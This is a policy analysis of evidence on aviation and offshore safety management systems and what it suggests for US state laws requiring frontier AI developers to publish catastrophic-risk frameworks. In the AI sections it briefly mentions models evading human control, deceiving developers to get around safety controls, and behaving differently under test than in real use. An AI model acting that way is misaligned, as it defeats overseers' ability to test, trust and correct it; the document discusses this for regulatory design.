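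CAST is a voluntary group of government agencies, airlines, manufacturers and unions. Its members formed it in 1997, after 13 major accidents had killed 841 people in 30 months, and adopted a White House commission's goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described its method in AeroSafety World (2007). CAST began with controlled flight into terrain, meaning accidents in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. One team studied ten accident reports, listed 106 possible measures and scored how well each would work. A second team considered whether the measures were affordable and practical, and combined the best of them into eight projects. CAST then did the same for other kinds of accident. By October 2007, its members had completed 40 of its 65 projects.

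ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview* explains how CAST measures risk:

fatality risk = sum of the share of people on board who died in each accident ÷ number of flights

Each accident counts as the share of people on board who died, so one that killed half of them counts as half a full planeload. From 1987 to 2000, the accidents added up to 43.9 full planeloads over about 118 million flights, or 3.7 per 10 million flights. An 83% fall would reduce that rate to about 0.6, which is one full planeload every 18 months with as many flights as in 2008.

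The FAA does not show how it calculated the 83%. The baseline must cover several years, because nobody on board a US airliner died in 1998 and one person did in 2008, so comparing those two years alone could not produce that figure.

The figure could also be partly a prediction. Matthews wrote that risk had fallen by 73% by the end of fiscal 2007, but CAST's analysts had estimated that number by looking at the accidents of 1987–2000 and judging how much of the risk CAST's own projects would have removed. Such an estimate is useful for choosing projects, but it does not measure how many people died afterwards.

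The accident record roughly supports the 83% figure. A fall that large would leave about 3.5 full planeloads of deaths over the five years 2004–08. The passenger accidents on the NTSB's list add up to about 2.8, and cargo crashes would add to that. The improvement also lasted. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) gives 13.9 planeloads for those 23 years, or 0.6 a year, compared with 3.1 a year in 1987–2000.

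However, a cargo crash that kills both pilots adds as much to fatality risk as a crash that kills 200 passengers. Based on the NTSB's passenger list, passenger flights under Part 121 account for only about 12 of the 43.9 planeloads in the baseline. Most of the rest presumably came from cargo flights and small commuter aircraft, both of which CAST included. A large part of the fall may therefore have come from flights that most airline passengers never took. Barnett (2007) pointed out in *Measure for Measure* that nobody agrees on the best way to measure the risk of flying.

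### Did voluntary safety management help?

The FAA's main argument for voluntary safety programmes is that they reveal problems early enough to fix them. According to an account of the agency's methods published by the road-safety regulator NHTSA (2016), voluntary reporting "significantly contributed" to the airlines' safety record. The FAA gives the example of terrain warning systems, which alert pilots when they are flying too close to the ground. Reports and flight data from many airlines showed that the systems sometimes gave false warnings and that pilots were starting to take the warnings less seriously. CAST developed two measures to reduce false warnings, and pilots then reported fewer of them.

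This is a good example of what safety data can do, because no accident investigation would have revealed that problem in time. CAST works much like an SMS for the whole industry, so its record is evidence that the method can work, but weaker evidence that every airline needs its own system.

Complete SMSs also came too late to explain the 83%. The FAA's pilot project began in 2007, a year before the period ended. Until then, most airlines had only some parts of an SMS, such as an ASAP, or none.

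The years after the Colgan crash, when most airlines were building an SMS, fit the argument for SMS better. Between 2000 and 2009, US airlines had seven accidents that killed passengers, not counting the September 11 hijackings. They then had none for nine years. If such accidents had continued at 0.7 a year, the chance of nine years without one would have been about 0.2%. That figure is a little too low, because the unusually long gap prompted the calculation, but luck is still an unlikely explanation.

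The low death rate over the same nine years is hard to credit to the legal requirement itself, because the period ended just after the March 2018 deadline. Some airlines may have acted early because they expected the rule, but the FAA could not yet enforce it.

A simple comparison of deaths before and after the deadline is misleading because one or two accidents decide the result. The first passenger death in nine years came a month after the deadline, and the Washington collision came seven years later, so the comparison would wrongly suggest that the rule made flying more dangerous. The FAA's *Increase Aviation Safety* (2020) gives 0.1 deaths per 100 million people on board in fiscal 2018 and 0.6 in fiscal 2019. The agency's target for 2019 was no more than 5.9, so the rate could have been more than nine times as high without the FAA missing its target.

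### Other explanations

Terrain warning systems have the clearest evidence behind them. Controlled flight into terrain accounted for about 19% of the fatality risk in 1987–2000, but these accidents largely disappeared after airlines installed the systems. AeroSafety World (2009) reported that no aircraft with a working terrain warning system had ever had such an accident. The effect of an SMS would be much harder to detect because it is meant to reduce every type of accident a little.

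Systems that warn pilots of other aircraft can explain only a small part of the fall, because mid-air collisions made up only about 3% of the risk in 1987–2000.

Loss of control in flight, the type of accident that killed everyone on Colgan 3407, accounted for 60%. CAST's projects to prevent it included better pilot training, clearer standard procedures and design changes in new aircraft, such as software that keeps pilots from exceeding the aircraft's limits. Airlines replace their fleets slowly, so a design change can keep reducing accidents for decades. Some of the improvement since 2009 may therefore come from decisions manufacturers made in the 1990s.

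After the Colgan crash, Congress also raised training and qualification standards for pilots and ordered new limits on their duty hours to reduce fatigue, as Elias notes in *Midair Collision in Washington, DC, Focuses National Attention on Aviation Safety*. An organisation quoted by the Miami Herald wrote that the US safety record is "largely due" to the 2010 Act that contained the new pilot standards. The Act came too late to explain the fall in the death rate before 2010. It could help explain the nine years without a passenger death, but it also ordered the SMS rule, so crediting the Act does not show whether the pilot rules or the SMS requirement contributed more.

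Flying has also become safer in the rest of the world. MIT's *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* reports that passengers worldwide had a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying per boarding in 1968–77 and a 1 in 13.7 million chance in 2018–22. Barnett, a co-author of the research, says the risk has halved about every ten years. This trend began decades before the international SMS standard of 2006. If SMS had made a large difference on its own, the risk might have fallen faster as countries adopted it. But the easiest improvements usually come first, so keeping up the pace may have required new methods, possibly including SMS.

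These causes also depend on one another. The FAA expects each airline to use its SMS to consider the hazards that CAST identifies, and FAA inspectors check whether it has. If CAST recommends new training and an airline introduces it after an SMS risk assessment, CAST, the SMS and the training all contribute to any resulting reduction in deaths. According to a chart published by ICAO, an estimated 2,251 fewer people died on US airlines in 1998–2015 than forecasters would have predicted. The chart lists SMS alongside CAST, voluntary reporting and data sharing but does not divide the lives saved among them.

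### How many years of data would it take?

If fatal accidents happen independently at a steady average rate of *r* a year, the chance of having none in *t* years is e^(–*rt*). With one fatal accident every five years on average, *r* is 0.2, and the chance of five years without one is e^(–1), or 37%. If an SMS halves the rate, the chance rises only to 61%.

Researchers would need 15 years without an accident to say that the old rate had less than a 5% chance of producing that result. Even if the SMS had halved the rate, there would be only a 22% chance of going that long without an accident, so the test would usually fail to detect the improvement.

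A better test allows for some accidents and compares their number with what the old rate would produce. If researchers accept a 5% risk of mistaking luck for an improvement and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real halving of the rate, they need about 97 years of data. They would expect 19 accidents in that time at the old rate and about 10 at the new rate, and they would conclude that safety had improved if there were 12 or fewer.

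| Fatal accident rate before the change | Years needed to detect a halving |
|---|---|
| 17 in nine years (all fatal accidents, 2000–08) | 10 |
| 5 in nine years (all fatal accidents, 2009–17) | 35 |
| 1 in five years | 97 |

The safer airlines become, the longer it takes to show that a new rule has made them safer. The figures in the table also depend on knowing the old accident rate exactly. If researchers had to estimate that rate from the accident record, at one accident every five years, they would need roughly 180 years of data from before the rule and another 180 from after it. Nothing else that affects safety could change during that time.

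Airbus' *Traffic and Accidents in 2025* averages worldwide accident rates over ten years because a single year can be misleading. Even ten years is far too short a period to detect a halving of the passenger death rate on US airlines.

### Can incidents stand in for accidents?

Incidents are common enough that a change in their rate would show up quickly, and the FAA already collects data on them through its ASIAS program. In 2018, the program's 46 airlines and its other members together accounted for 99% of US commercial airline operations. But incidents work as a leading indicator only if they are of a kind that leads to fatal crashes.

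Even the official accident rate can be a poor guide to the risk of a fatal crash. It rose from 0.30 per 100,000 departures in 1990 to 0.49 in 2000, while the rate of fatal accidents fell by about two thirds. The addition of commuter airlines in 1997 does not explain the rise, because the total rate had already reached 0.45 in 1996. An event counts as an accident if even one person is seriously injured, so turbulence causes many accidents by throwing flight attendants around the cabin. Matthews wrote that turbulence had killed only four people in 50 years. An airline could therefore greatly reduce its accident rate by preventing turbulence injuries without making a crash any less likely.

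The number of employee reports is also hard to interpret, because an SMS is supposed to encourage people to report more. Suppose an airline has 1,000 hazardous events a year and employees report 20% of them, or 200. After the airline introduces an SMS, the number of events falls to 750, but employees now report 40% of them, or 300. Reports have risen by 50% although the airline has become safer. Reports can also fall while the danger grows, if employees lose trust in the system.

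Flight recorder data avoid this problem. Researchers could count how often aircraft set off terrain warnings or land from unstable approaches, both of which are clearly linked to fatal crashes. They would have to count events the same way before and after the SMS began, and adjust for changes in the number of flights and the airports served.

Some warning signs are too rare for even this to work well. According to AIN, airliners worldwide had four accidents related to mid-air collisions in 2025, compared with three in the previous five years combined. The increase is a reason to investigate collision risk, but seven events are too few to establish a trend.

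Warnings in safety data are also easier to find after a crash than before one. Aviation Week's *Your Next Accident May Be Hiding In Your Data* points out that investigators who search safety databases after an accident already know what they are looking for. Before an accident, an airline's safety staff have to pick out the important hazard from thousands of reports about hazards that may never hurt anyone. To test whether an SMS can do that, researchers would need a record of which hazards the airline ranked as serious before any accident.

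## What do studies comparing companies with and without these systems find?

Companies that choose to adopt a safety management system tend to have fewer injuries than similar companies without one. The strongest study estimates that the system itself reduced injuries by about 20%. But almost all of this evidence concerns everyday injuries, not plane crashes or blowouts, and most of it comes from companies that adopted a system voluntarily.

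### What the systematic reviews found

A systematic review searches for every study on a question, using rules set in advance, and judges how reliable each one is. *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012), written for Australia's transport accident investigator, screened 2,009 articles and kept 37. Of these, 23 dealt with workplace injuries and only 14 with rare major accidents.

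Three of the 37 studies concerned aviation, and none compared accident rates at airlines with and without an SMS. One examined errors by maintenance workers, and another used a survey to work out which parts of an SMS influence the others. In the third, from the United Arab Emirates, Remawi and colleagues found that employees' attitudes to unsafe acts improved after a company introduced an SMS.

About half the studies relied on what people said about safety at their own company. LaMontagne and colleagues ran the only randomised trial, at 15 American manufacturing sites. The intervention improved the sites' safety programmes, but the researchers did not report whether fewer workers got hurt.

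Thomas wrote in the review's summary that an SMS "does appear to reduce accidents", but conceded in the discussion that even the latest research could not adequately answer whether it does. For major accidents, the statement in the discussion fits the evidence better, because the studies that found lower accident rates at certified companies had counted workplace injuries in manufacturing and chemicals. Darby (2013), discussing the review in *SMS Under the Microscope*, raised the question of whether the idea of an SMS had been "oversold".

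Among the studies Thomas kept, Elliott and colleagues found only weak evidence that injury rates at American companies predicted catastrophic accidents, which fits the National Academies' warning about injury rates offshore. Hurst and colleagues tested a standard audit of safety management at hazardous European sites and found that its scores predicted neither lost-time injuries nor leaks of dangerous material.

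Robson, Clarke and colleagues (2007), in *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions*, found 23 relevant articles and judged 13 good enough to use, but only one was of high quality. The results were mostly positive, with some showing no effect and none showing harm. Even so, the reviewers could not recommend for or against these systems because the studies were few, mostly weak and too different from one another. In an earlier report, *The Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems*, Robson, Clarke and colleagues (2005) also suspected publication bias, meaning that successful programmes get written up and failures do not.

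Newer reviews have not settled the question. RAND Europe, a research institute, found 2,147 reviews of workplace safety measures for Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025) but could use only 53. The foundation called the task challenging because researchers in different fields analyse safety measures in very different ways. Gilbert (2023) reviewed 29 publications on SMS in US general aviation, which is mostly private and business flying, but the main findings concern awareness of SMS, not accidents.

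### How safer companies can make a system look effective

Suppose five careful airlines have 2 serious incidents per 100,000 flights and five others have 4. The careful airlines adopt an SMS, which has no effect. Over the next few years, all ten install a better cockpit warning device, which cuts incidents by a quarter.

| Incidents per 100,000 flights | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
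| Airlines that adopted an SMS | 2.0 | 1.5 | –25% |
| Airlines that did not | 4.0 | 3.0 | –25% |

Comparing the two groups afterwards would show half as many incidents at the airlines with an SMS, and comparing only the adopters before and after would show a 25% improvement. It would be wrong to credit the SMS for either result. Comparing the change at the adopters with the change at the other airlines, a method called difference-in-differences, would correctly show no effect.

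Even this method fails if something else changes only at the companies that adopt an SMS. A new chief executive who cares about safety might introduce an SMS and replace worn-out equipment in the same year.

### The best evidence on voluntary systems

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, studied American workplaces from 1995 to 2016. Some had been certified by outside auditors as meeting OHSAS 18001, a voluntary standard for managing safety at work. The researchers matched these with uncertified workplaces that had a similar estimated likelihood of seeking certification, and used difference-in-differences.

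Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, as in the airline example. Certification then reduced cases by a further 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%. The study cannot rule out that other changes made around the same time contributed to the fall. Employers also record these cases themselves, so some of the fall could be due to employers becoming stricter about which cases they record.

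Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 publicly listed American manufacturers. Safety improved more after certification than the researchers would have expected without it. The gains were larger at companies with complex operations where a problem in one part quickly affects the rest. Airlines and drilling rigs fit that description, but a study of factories is only weak evidence about them.

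Selection can also hide a benefit of certification. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, analysed interviews with managers at 5,147 Spanish companies, 1,898 of them certified. Certification was most common in dangerous industries. In construction, 45% of companies had it, compared with 29% of organisations in public administration and education. A simple comparison across the whole economy therefore makes certified companies look worse than they are.

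The certified companies had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and the others had 62, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers allowed for industry and size, certification had a small but statistically significant link to fewer minor accidents, but no such link to fewer serious ones. Certified companies had more deaths, although the difference was significant only in the mining and manufacturing group. The data come from a single survey, so they cannot show whether a company's accident rate changed after it was certified.

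The Spanish and American results are compatible. Companies in more dangerous industries may be more likely to seek certification, while the safer workplaces within each industry are the ones that apply.

### What the airline audit figures show

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' global trade body, runs a safety audit called IOSA and lists the airlines that pass. IATA (2023) reported that airlines on the list had 1.40 accidents per million flights since 2005, 60% lower than the rate of 3.49 for other airlines. In 2022 the gap was wider, at 0.70 against 2.82.

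These figures don't adjust for other differences between the two groups, so they have the same weakness as the first comparison in the example. Airlines must pass the audit to belong to IATA, and Darby (2011) reported that its members carried 93% of scheduled international traffic. The airlines outside the programme probably include more small carriers that fly older aircraft and use less well-equipped airports. IATA's *Fact sheet safety audits* lists 916 standards in the audit manual, so even a real effect of the audit would not be an effect of SMS alone.

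The result also depends on whether accidents or deaths are compared, because one crash can reverse a comparison of deaths. In 2022 a China Eastern crash killed 132 people and a Precision Air crash killed 19, out of 158 deaths worldwide, according to 256 Business News' *IOSA measures up to its weight in gold*. China Eastern was on the IOSA list and Precision Air belonged to IATA, so airlines covered by the audit accounted for 151 of the 158 deaths, even though their accident rate that year was a quarter of other airlines' rate.

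Robson and colleagues describe a small aviation trial that compared sites before and after the introduction of a safety programme called INDICATE. In 1995 Edkins introduced it at one base of an Australian regional airline and used another base as a control. The first base, which had 81 employees, got a safety manager, group discussions of hazards, regular meetings with managers, a database and feedback to staff. Both bases got a confidential reporting system.

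Over eight months, employees at the first base filed 48 hazard reports, and the airline took 13 actions in response. Employees at the control base filed 9, and the airline apparently took no action. Employees at the first base also came to see common hazards as less dangerous, which could reflect better controls or false confidence. The trial did not measure accidents, and Edkins did not choose the bases at random. Still, the trial is some evidence that a reporting channel achieves little if the company does not discuss and act on the reports.

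### What happens when the law requires a system?

A company that volunteers for certification probably expects to benefit from it, so the 20% result may not apply to a company that certifies only because the law requires it. A mandate could have a smaller effect if unwilling companies do only the minimum, or a larger one if they have more unaddressed hazards.

Robson and colleagues found five usable studies of mandatory systems, three from Norway and two from Canada. From January 1992, Norway required every enterprise to have a health and safety management system. In a 1993 survey of 2,092 enterprises, 8% had finished setting one up, and more than half of those that had not started had never heard of the rule. By 1996, 45% had a complete system.

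Saksvik and Nytrø used the 1993 survey to compare enterprises at different stages. Those further ahead had a better trend in absenteeism, but the comparison showed no significant link with accidents. This is weak evidence that the rule failed, because the accident data ended in mid-1992, about six months after the rule took effect. A later Norwegian study, which Thomas included, found significantly better safety at companies that had fully complied. But companies choose how promptly to obey a law, so this comparison has a selection problem as well.

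Ontario passed a law in 1979 that required joint safety committees of workers and managers in firms with more than 20 employees. Lewchuk and colleagues studied 637 workplaces and estimated that the law reduced lost-time injuries by 18% in manufacturing. They found no significant effect in retail. The province also changed its workers' compensation scheme during the period, which could explain part of the fall.

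The Ontario estimate comes from comparing the years before and after the law. Comparing firms just above and below a threshold, such as 20 employees, is a better test, because firms with 19 and 21 workers are likely to be similar in most other ways. Staggered deadlines also allow a fairer comparison, because companies do not choose when the law starts to apply to them.

The table ranks the main comparisons by how well their design separates the effect of a system from other differences. It leaves out the randomised trial, which did not report injuries. INDICATE ranks below Ontario because it had only one site in each group.

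| Study, strongest design first | Voluntary or legal | Basis of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Voluntary | Changes at matched workplaces | 20% fewer injuries and illnesses |
| Lo and colleagues | Voluntary | Change beyond what was expected | Better safety |
| Lewchuk and colleagues, Ontario | Legal | Years before and after the law | 18% fewer lost-time injuries in manufacturing, no clear effect in retail |
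| Edkins, INDICATE | Voluntary | Changes at two bases of one airline | More hazard reports and actions |
| Saksvik and Nytrø, Norway | Legal | Enterprises at different stages | No significant link with accidents |
| Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues | Voluntary | One survey, adjusted for industry and size | Slightly fewer minor accidents |
| IATA | Voluntary or a condition of membership | Unadjusted accident rates | 60% lower accident rate |

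### Which parts of a system matter?

Researchers disagree about which parts of a safety management system help most. Aksorn and Hadikusumo's study of Thai construction, one of those Thomas reviewed, linked lower accident rates to accident investigations, site inspections, control of subcontractors and safety incentives. Wurzelbacher and Jin, who studied American manufacturers, singled out finding hazards, tracking whether they had been controlled, and promoting health. In the Netherlands, Hale and colleagues found that programmes worked better when they got workers and line managers talking and helped the company learn from monitoring.

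Management commitment and communication about safety are the factors most often linked to better safety, but mainly in surveys that ask the same people about both their managers and their safety. A worker's general opinion of the company may influence both ratings, which would link them even if commitment had no effect on accidents. Offshore research in Britain by Mearns and colleagues is more persuasive because it also found a link between management commitment and official accident statistics.

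Thomas suggested that the effort a company puts into the whole system may matter more than any single part. He also warned that companies keep adding components and rarely drop any, so the most useful ones may get less time and money. Managers have little evidence to help them decide what to cut.

### When does paperwork improve safety?

The safety researchers Rae and Provan distinguish "safety work" (what an organisation does in the name of safety) from the "safety of work" (how safe the job itself is). A signed risk assessment is safety work, but it makes the job safer only if someone does the job differently because of it.

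Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suspected that many Spanish companies wanted a certificate for their image and hardly changed how people worked. They inferred this from the weak link between certification and accidents and from research on other standards, not from direct observation. Evidence from Norway is more direct. Among enterprises that answered questions about the new rule's effects, 58% reported better documentation but only 46% reported more or better risk assessment, so at least 12% reported the first without the second. In 1997 the government revised the rule to put more weight on activities and results and less on documents.

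But a company also needs records to learn from its mistakes. In the early 1990s, a teaching hospital in Winnipeg with about 6,000 employees began using databases of injuries and hazards to decide where to act. Its measures included new equipment to prevent needle injuries and early treatment for back injuries. Yassi reported that the hospital's workers' compensation rate fell by 23% between 1990 and 1995, compared with an average of 7% across Manitoba. Results from one hospital cannot prove that the method works elsewhere, but its staff could not have found patterns in injuries and hazards without records. After Colgan destroyed its detailed training files, the airline's managers could no longer search them for patterns.

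Outsiders need documents as well, as the auditors did at American Airlines and the investigators did at Black Elk.

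## What do these rules suggest for laws that require AI safety processes?

Three US states have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Like Part 5 and SEMS, these laws are management-based, so each company chooses its own controls and decides how much risk is acceptable. Airlines and offshore operators produced the required documents, but officials had trouble telling whether the systems worked. AI regulators will probably have the same trouble, and they have far fewer technical rules to enforce in the meantime.

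### AI laws in December 2026

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. That law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its main duties start a year later.

All three laws cover "frontier models", general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most duties fall on frontier model developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear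 weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

The California law, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a "frontier AI framework" covering ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, what it does about them, and how it reviews the risk before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

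New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and later signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments create an office within the state's financial regulator to administer the law (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Developers fund the office, which may write further rules.

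Illinois added an annual audit by an independent firm, starting in 2028. California's bill had included audits from 2030, but legislators removed them to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Illinois legislators kept the audit requirement but postponed its start from 2027. Capitol News Illinois reported that they also clarified the auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets, after hearing concerns from several groups, including the AI developer Anthropic.

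The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to assess and manage risks, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes. The Act's most demanding duties have a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice as one way to show that they comply.

Congress has not overridden the state laws. The federal attempts so far are an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would keep stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband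 Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her co-sponsor had not yet agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

### Comparing the AI laws with Part 5 and SEMS

| Feature | Part 5 | SEMS | The three state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written framework | Airline writes an SMS, which the FAA accepts | Operator writes a SEMS without prior approval | Developer publishes a framework without prior approval |
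| Named responsible executive | One executive who controls money and staff | Named managers, and one person with the final say on each facility | None, only a description of internal governance |
| Hazard identification | Four events trigger a risk assessment | Analysis of each facility and job | Developer sets its own danger thresholds and reviews risks before release or extensive internal use |
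| Incident reporting | SMS data can stay with the airline; other rules cover accidents | Yearly injury and spill figures; other rules cover serious incidents | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Protected employee reporting | Confidential channel, but no ban on punishment | Right to stop dangerous work without reprisal | Anonymous channel and ban on retaliation in California and Illinois; nothing in New York |
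| Outside audit | None, but FAA inspectors examine the SMS | Every three years, led by an accredited firm | Every year from 2028, in Illinois only |
| Regulator's access to data | Inspectors examine the airline's records, sometimes only under supervision | Audit reports and corrective action plans | Summaries of risk assessments and, in Illinois, a redacted audit report |
| Penalties | Fines or suspension | Fines or loss of the right to operate | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $1 million, then $3 million, in the other two |

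The state laws are stricter than Part 5 in some ways. They require developers to publish their frameworks, so journalists, researchers and competitors can read them, while an airline's SMS stays private. They also penalise a developer for failing to follow its own framework. But this gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because each specific promise is one more they could break.

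Developers must report "critical safety incidents", but the definition of that term covers very few near misses. Three of its four categories require that harm has already occurred. For example, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) counts only if it results in death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An airline that recorded only events this severe would not have noticed its unstable approaches.

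The AI laws in California and Illinois protect staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report that their employer is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law. ASAP also protects people who report their own mistakes. An AI engineer who accidentally gave a model access to the wrong network would have little assurance under the state laws that it was safe to admit the mistake.

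The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum for one violation is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company in the law's top tier, which takes in $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. If a proper risk assessment delayed a profitable release by a month, a company that weighed only the penalty against the lost profit would skip it. Fines for several violations would add up, and bad publicity may matter more than the fines. But none of the three laws lets officials stop a release because a developer's safety process is poor, whereas BSEE can begin proceedings to remove an offshore operator.

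### Who wants to copy aviation?

AI researchers often cite aviation as a model, but usually for practices other than the SMS. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that reporting on risks would bring AI closer to aviation's practice, allowing developers to learn from one another and outside experts to check their claims. The paper also suggests that developers would be less likely to sacrifice safety for speed if they had to report safety test results.

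*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes the use of safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. Requiring a safety case would go further than the state AI laws, because a company would have to defend a conclusion about safety as well as describe its process. This would partly address the Chemical Safety Board's complaint that SEMS requires activities but no particular level of safety. But someone would still have to judge whether the argument is sound, and FAA inspectors struggled to judge much simpler explanations from airlines.

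*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that regulation and innovation are compatible, citing aviation, where it says regulation contributed to a more than 1,000-fold improvement in safety. This is a reasonable argument against the idea that safety rules stop an industry from growing, but it only weakly supports requiring a safety process in particular, because most of the improvement came before any airline had to have an SMS.

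Two other papers regard aviation as a useful example but see limits to the comparison. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recommends aviation's rules on documenting software and having outsiders validate it, but warns that AI may gain unforeseen capabilities, cause harm while still in development or be used in unpredictable ways. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that AI capabilities change so quickly that an audit before release has to assess something that is still changing. It adds that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about what makes an aircraft airworthy.

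AI governance researchers pay less attention to offshore drilling than to aviation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, names civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance as the industries besides nuclear power from which researchers draw lessons on managing risk. But offshore drilling may be the closer match, because SEMS relies on private auditors, as Illinois will for AI, and because the accidents regulators most want to prevent are too rare for accident counts to show whether the rules work.

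### Where the comparison holds

AI developers know more about their products than any official does. Only the developer sees how its staff use an unreleased model, or which tests the model failed before the company adjusted it. Coglianese and Lazer would see this as a good case for a management-based rule, but also as one where a company can easily leave awkward hazards out of its plan.

Documents are also easier to check than practice. A state lawyer can confirm in an afternoon that a framework covers all ten topics. Finding out whether managers delay a release when a model crosses a danger threshold requires reading internal messages and interviewing the people who made the decision. BSEE's early compliance rate of 96% measured something closer to whether the documents were complete.

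Auditors could depend more on their clients in AI than in offshore drilling. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and bars developers from linking payment to the audit's result. But the developer still chooses the auditor every year. An offshore audit firm that loses one client can approach dozens of other operators. Few companies both train models above the threshold and earn $500 million a year, so an AI auditor with a reputation for strictness could soon run out of clients.

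### Where the comparison fails

Aviation safety experts had decades of accident reports to help them choose their measures. AI developers have no similar record of catastrophes, so their thresholds for dangerous capabilities rest mostly on judgement.

AI developers can test a model in the same dangerous situation thousands of times, which airlines can't do with real aircraft. These tests could supply the near-miss data that the reporting rules mostly leave out. But they are only useful if the model behaves in a test as it would in real use, and a model that deceives its developer might not.

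Aviation and drilling also have agreed technical standards, and SEMS makes a specific industry document binding. The state AI laws require developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", without specifying them. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said on 1 December that legislators must first define what an AI audit would measure. He suggested using standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. His group's members would benefit from a delay, but the objection is sound, because two auditors without a common standard could reach opposite conclusions about the same developer.

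The most important difference is that the AI laws lack detailed rules alongside the process requirement. FAA inspectors who could not judge an airline's risk ratings could still enforce the maintenance rules, and BSEE's investigators relied on the welding and gas-detector rules after the Black Elk explosion. If an AI developer's framework is weak, officials have little else to enforce.

Hazards in aviation and drilling also change slowly. An airline may fly the same type of aircraft for 20 years, and a lesson from the first year still applies in the last. If an AI developer released a new model every four months, an annual audit could describe models that most customers had stopped using. Writing a technical standard into the law would not fully solve this, because the law can keep relying on an old standard. The SEMS rule still relied on one from 2004 in August 2026.

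### Questions for people who write AI safety laws

Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who is preparing an AI bill, said at the same event that his colleagues were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors. They also want to avoid expanding government. New York and Illinois already charge developers for the cost of running their laws. A state could add the audit fee to such a charge and assign the auditor itself. This would require a few expert staff but not a large inspectorate.

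**Does anyone check that corrections work?** The Illinois law requires auditors to describe material deviations from the law and lets them recommend improvements, but it does not require the developer to respond with a plan. SEMS does require a plan, but many operators still fixed only the example the auditor had seen. An AI law could require the developer to name a person and a deadline for each correction and to say in advance what result would show that it had worked. The next auditor would then check that result.

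**What must the auditor examine?** The Illinois audit tests whether a developer has "substantially complied" with the law, including by following its own framework, so a developer could pass even if its framework sets danger thresholds too high. The auditors at American Airlines learned most from a random sample of decisions. An AI auditor could similarly choose several past releases, read the evidence managers had at the time and repeat some of the tests.

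**Can auditors and officials see the evidence?** The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to unredacted material but let developers restrict note-taking and copying. The state receives only a redacted report. These limits protect secrets that thieves or foreign governments may want, but they resemble the ones that hampered FAA inspectors at United. A compromise would be to keep the auditor's notes in a secure room at the company, where next year's auditor and a few state officials could read them.

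**Which near misses must developers report?** A law could also require developers to report thefts of model weights and losses of control that hurt nobody. Developers might be more open if these reports went to a separate statistical agency, as reports of offshore equipment failures do. But the regulator would then not know which company had the problem, so developers should probably report serious near misses directly to the regulator.

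Part 5 requires each airline to state which managers may accept a risk and to make one executive responsible for safety. An AI law could require the same of AI developers at almost no cost. If a model later caused harm, investigators would know who had decided to release it.

Canada cut direct inspections as it moved inspectors to work on safety management systems. A state that relies on private audits could make a similar mistake by never hiring people who can test AI models themselves.

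### Is a process requirement worth having without a technical standard?

The lack of a standard is a reason to expect less from these laws, but also part of the case for them. If a government knew which controls made an AI model safe, it could require those controls. When it doesn't know, and can't wait for enough catastrophes to measure results, its best option may be to require developers to look for dangers and record what they find.

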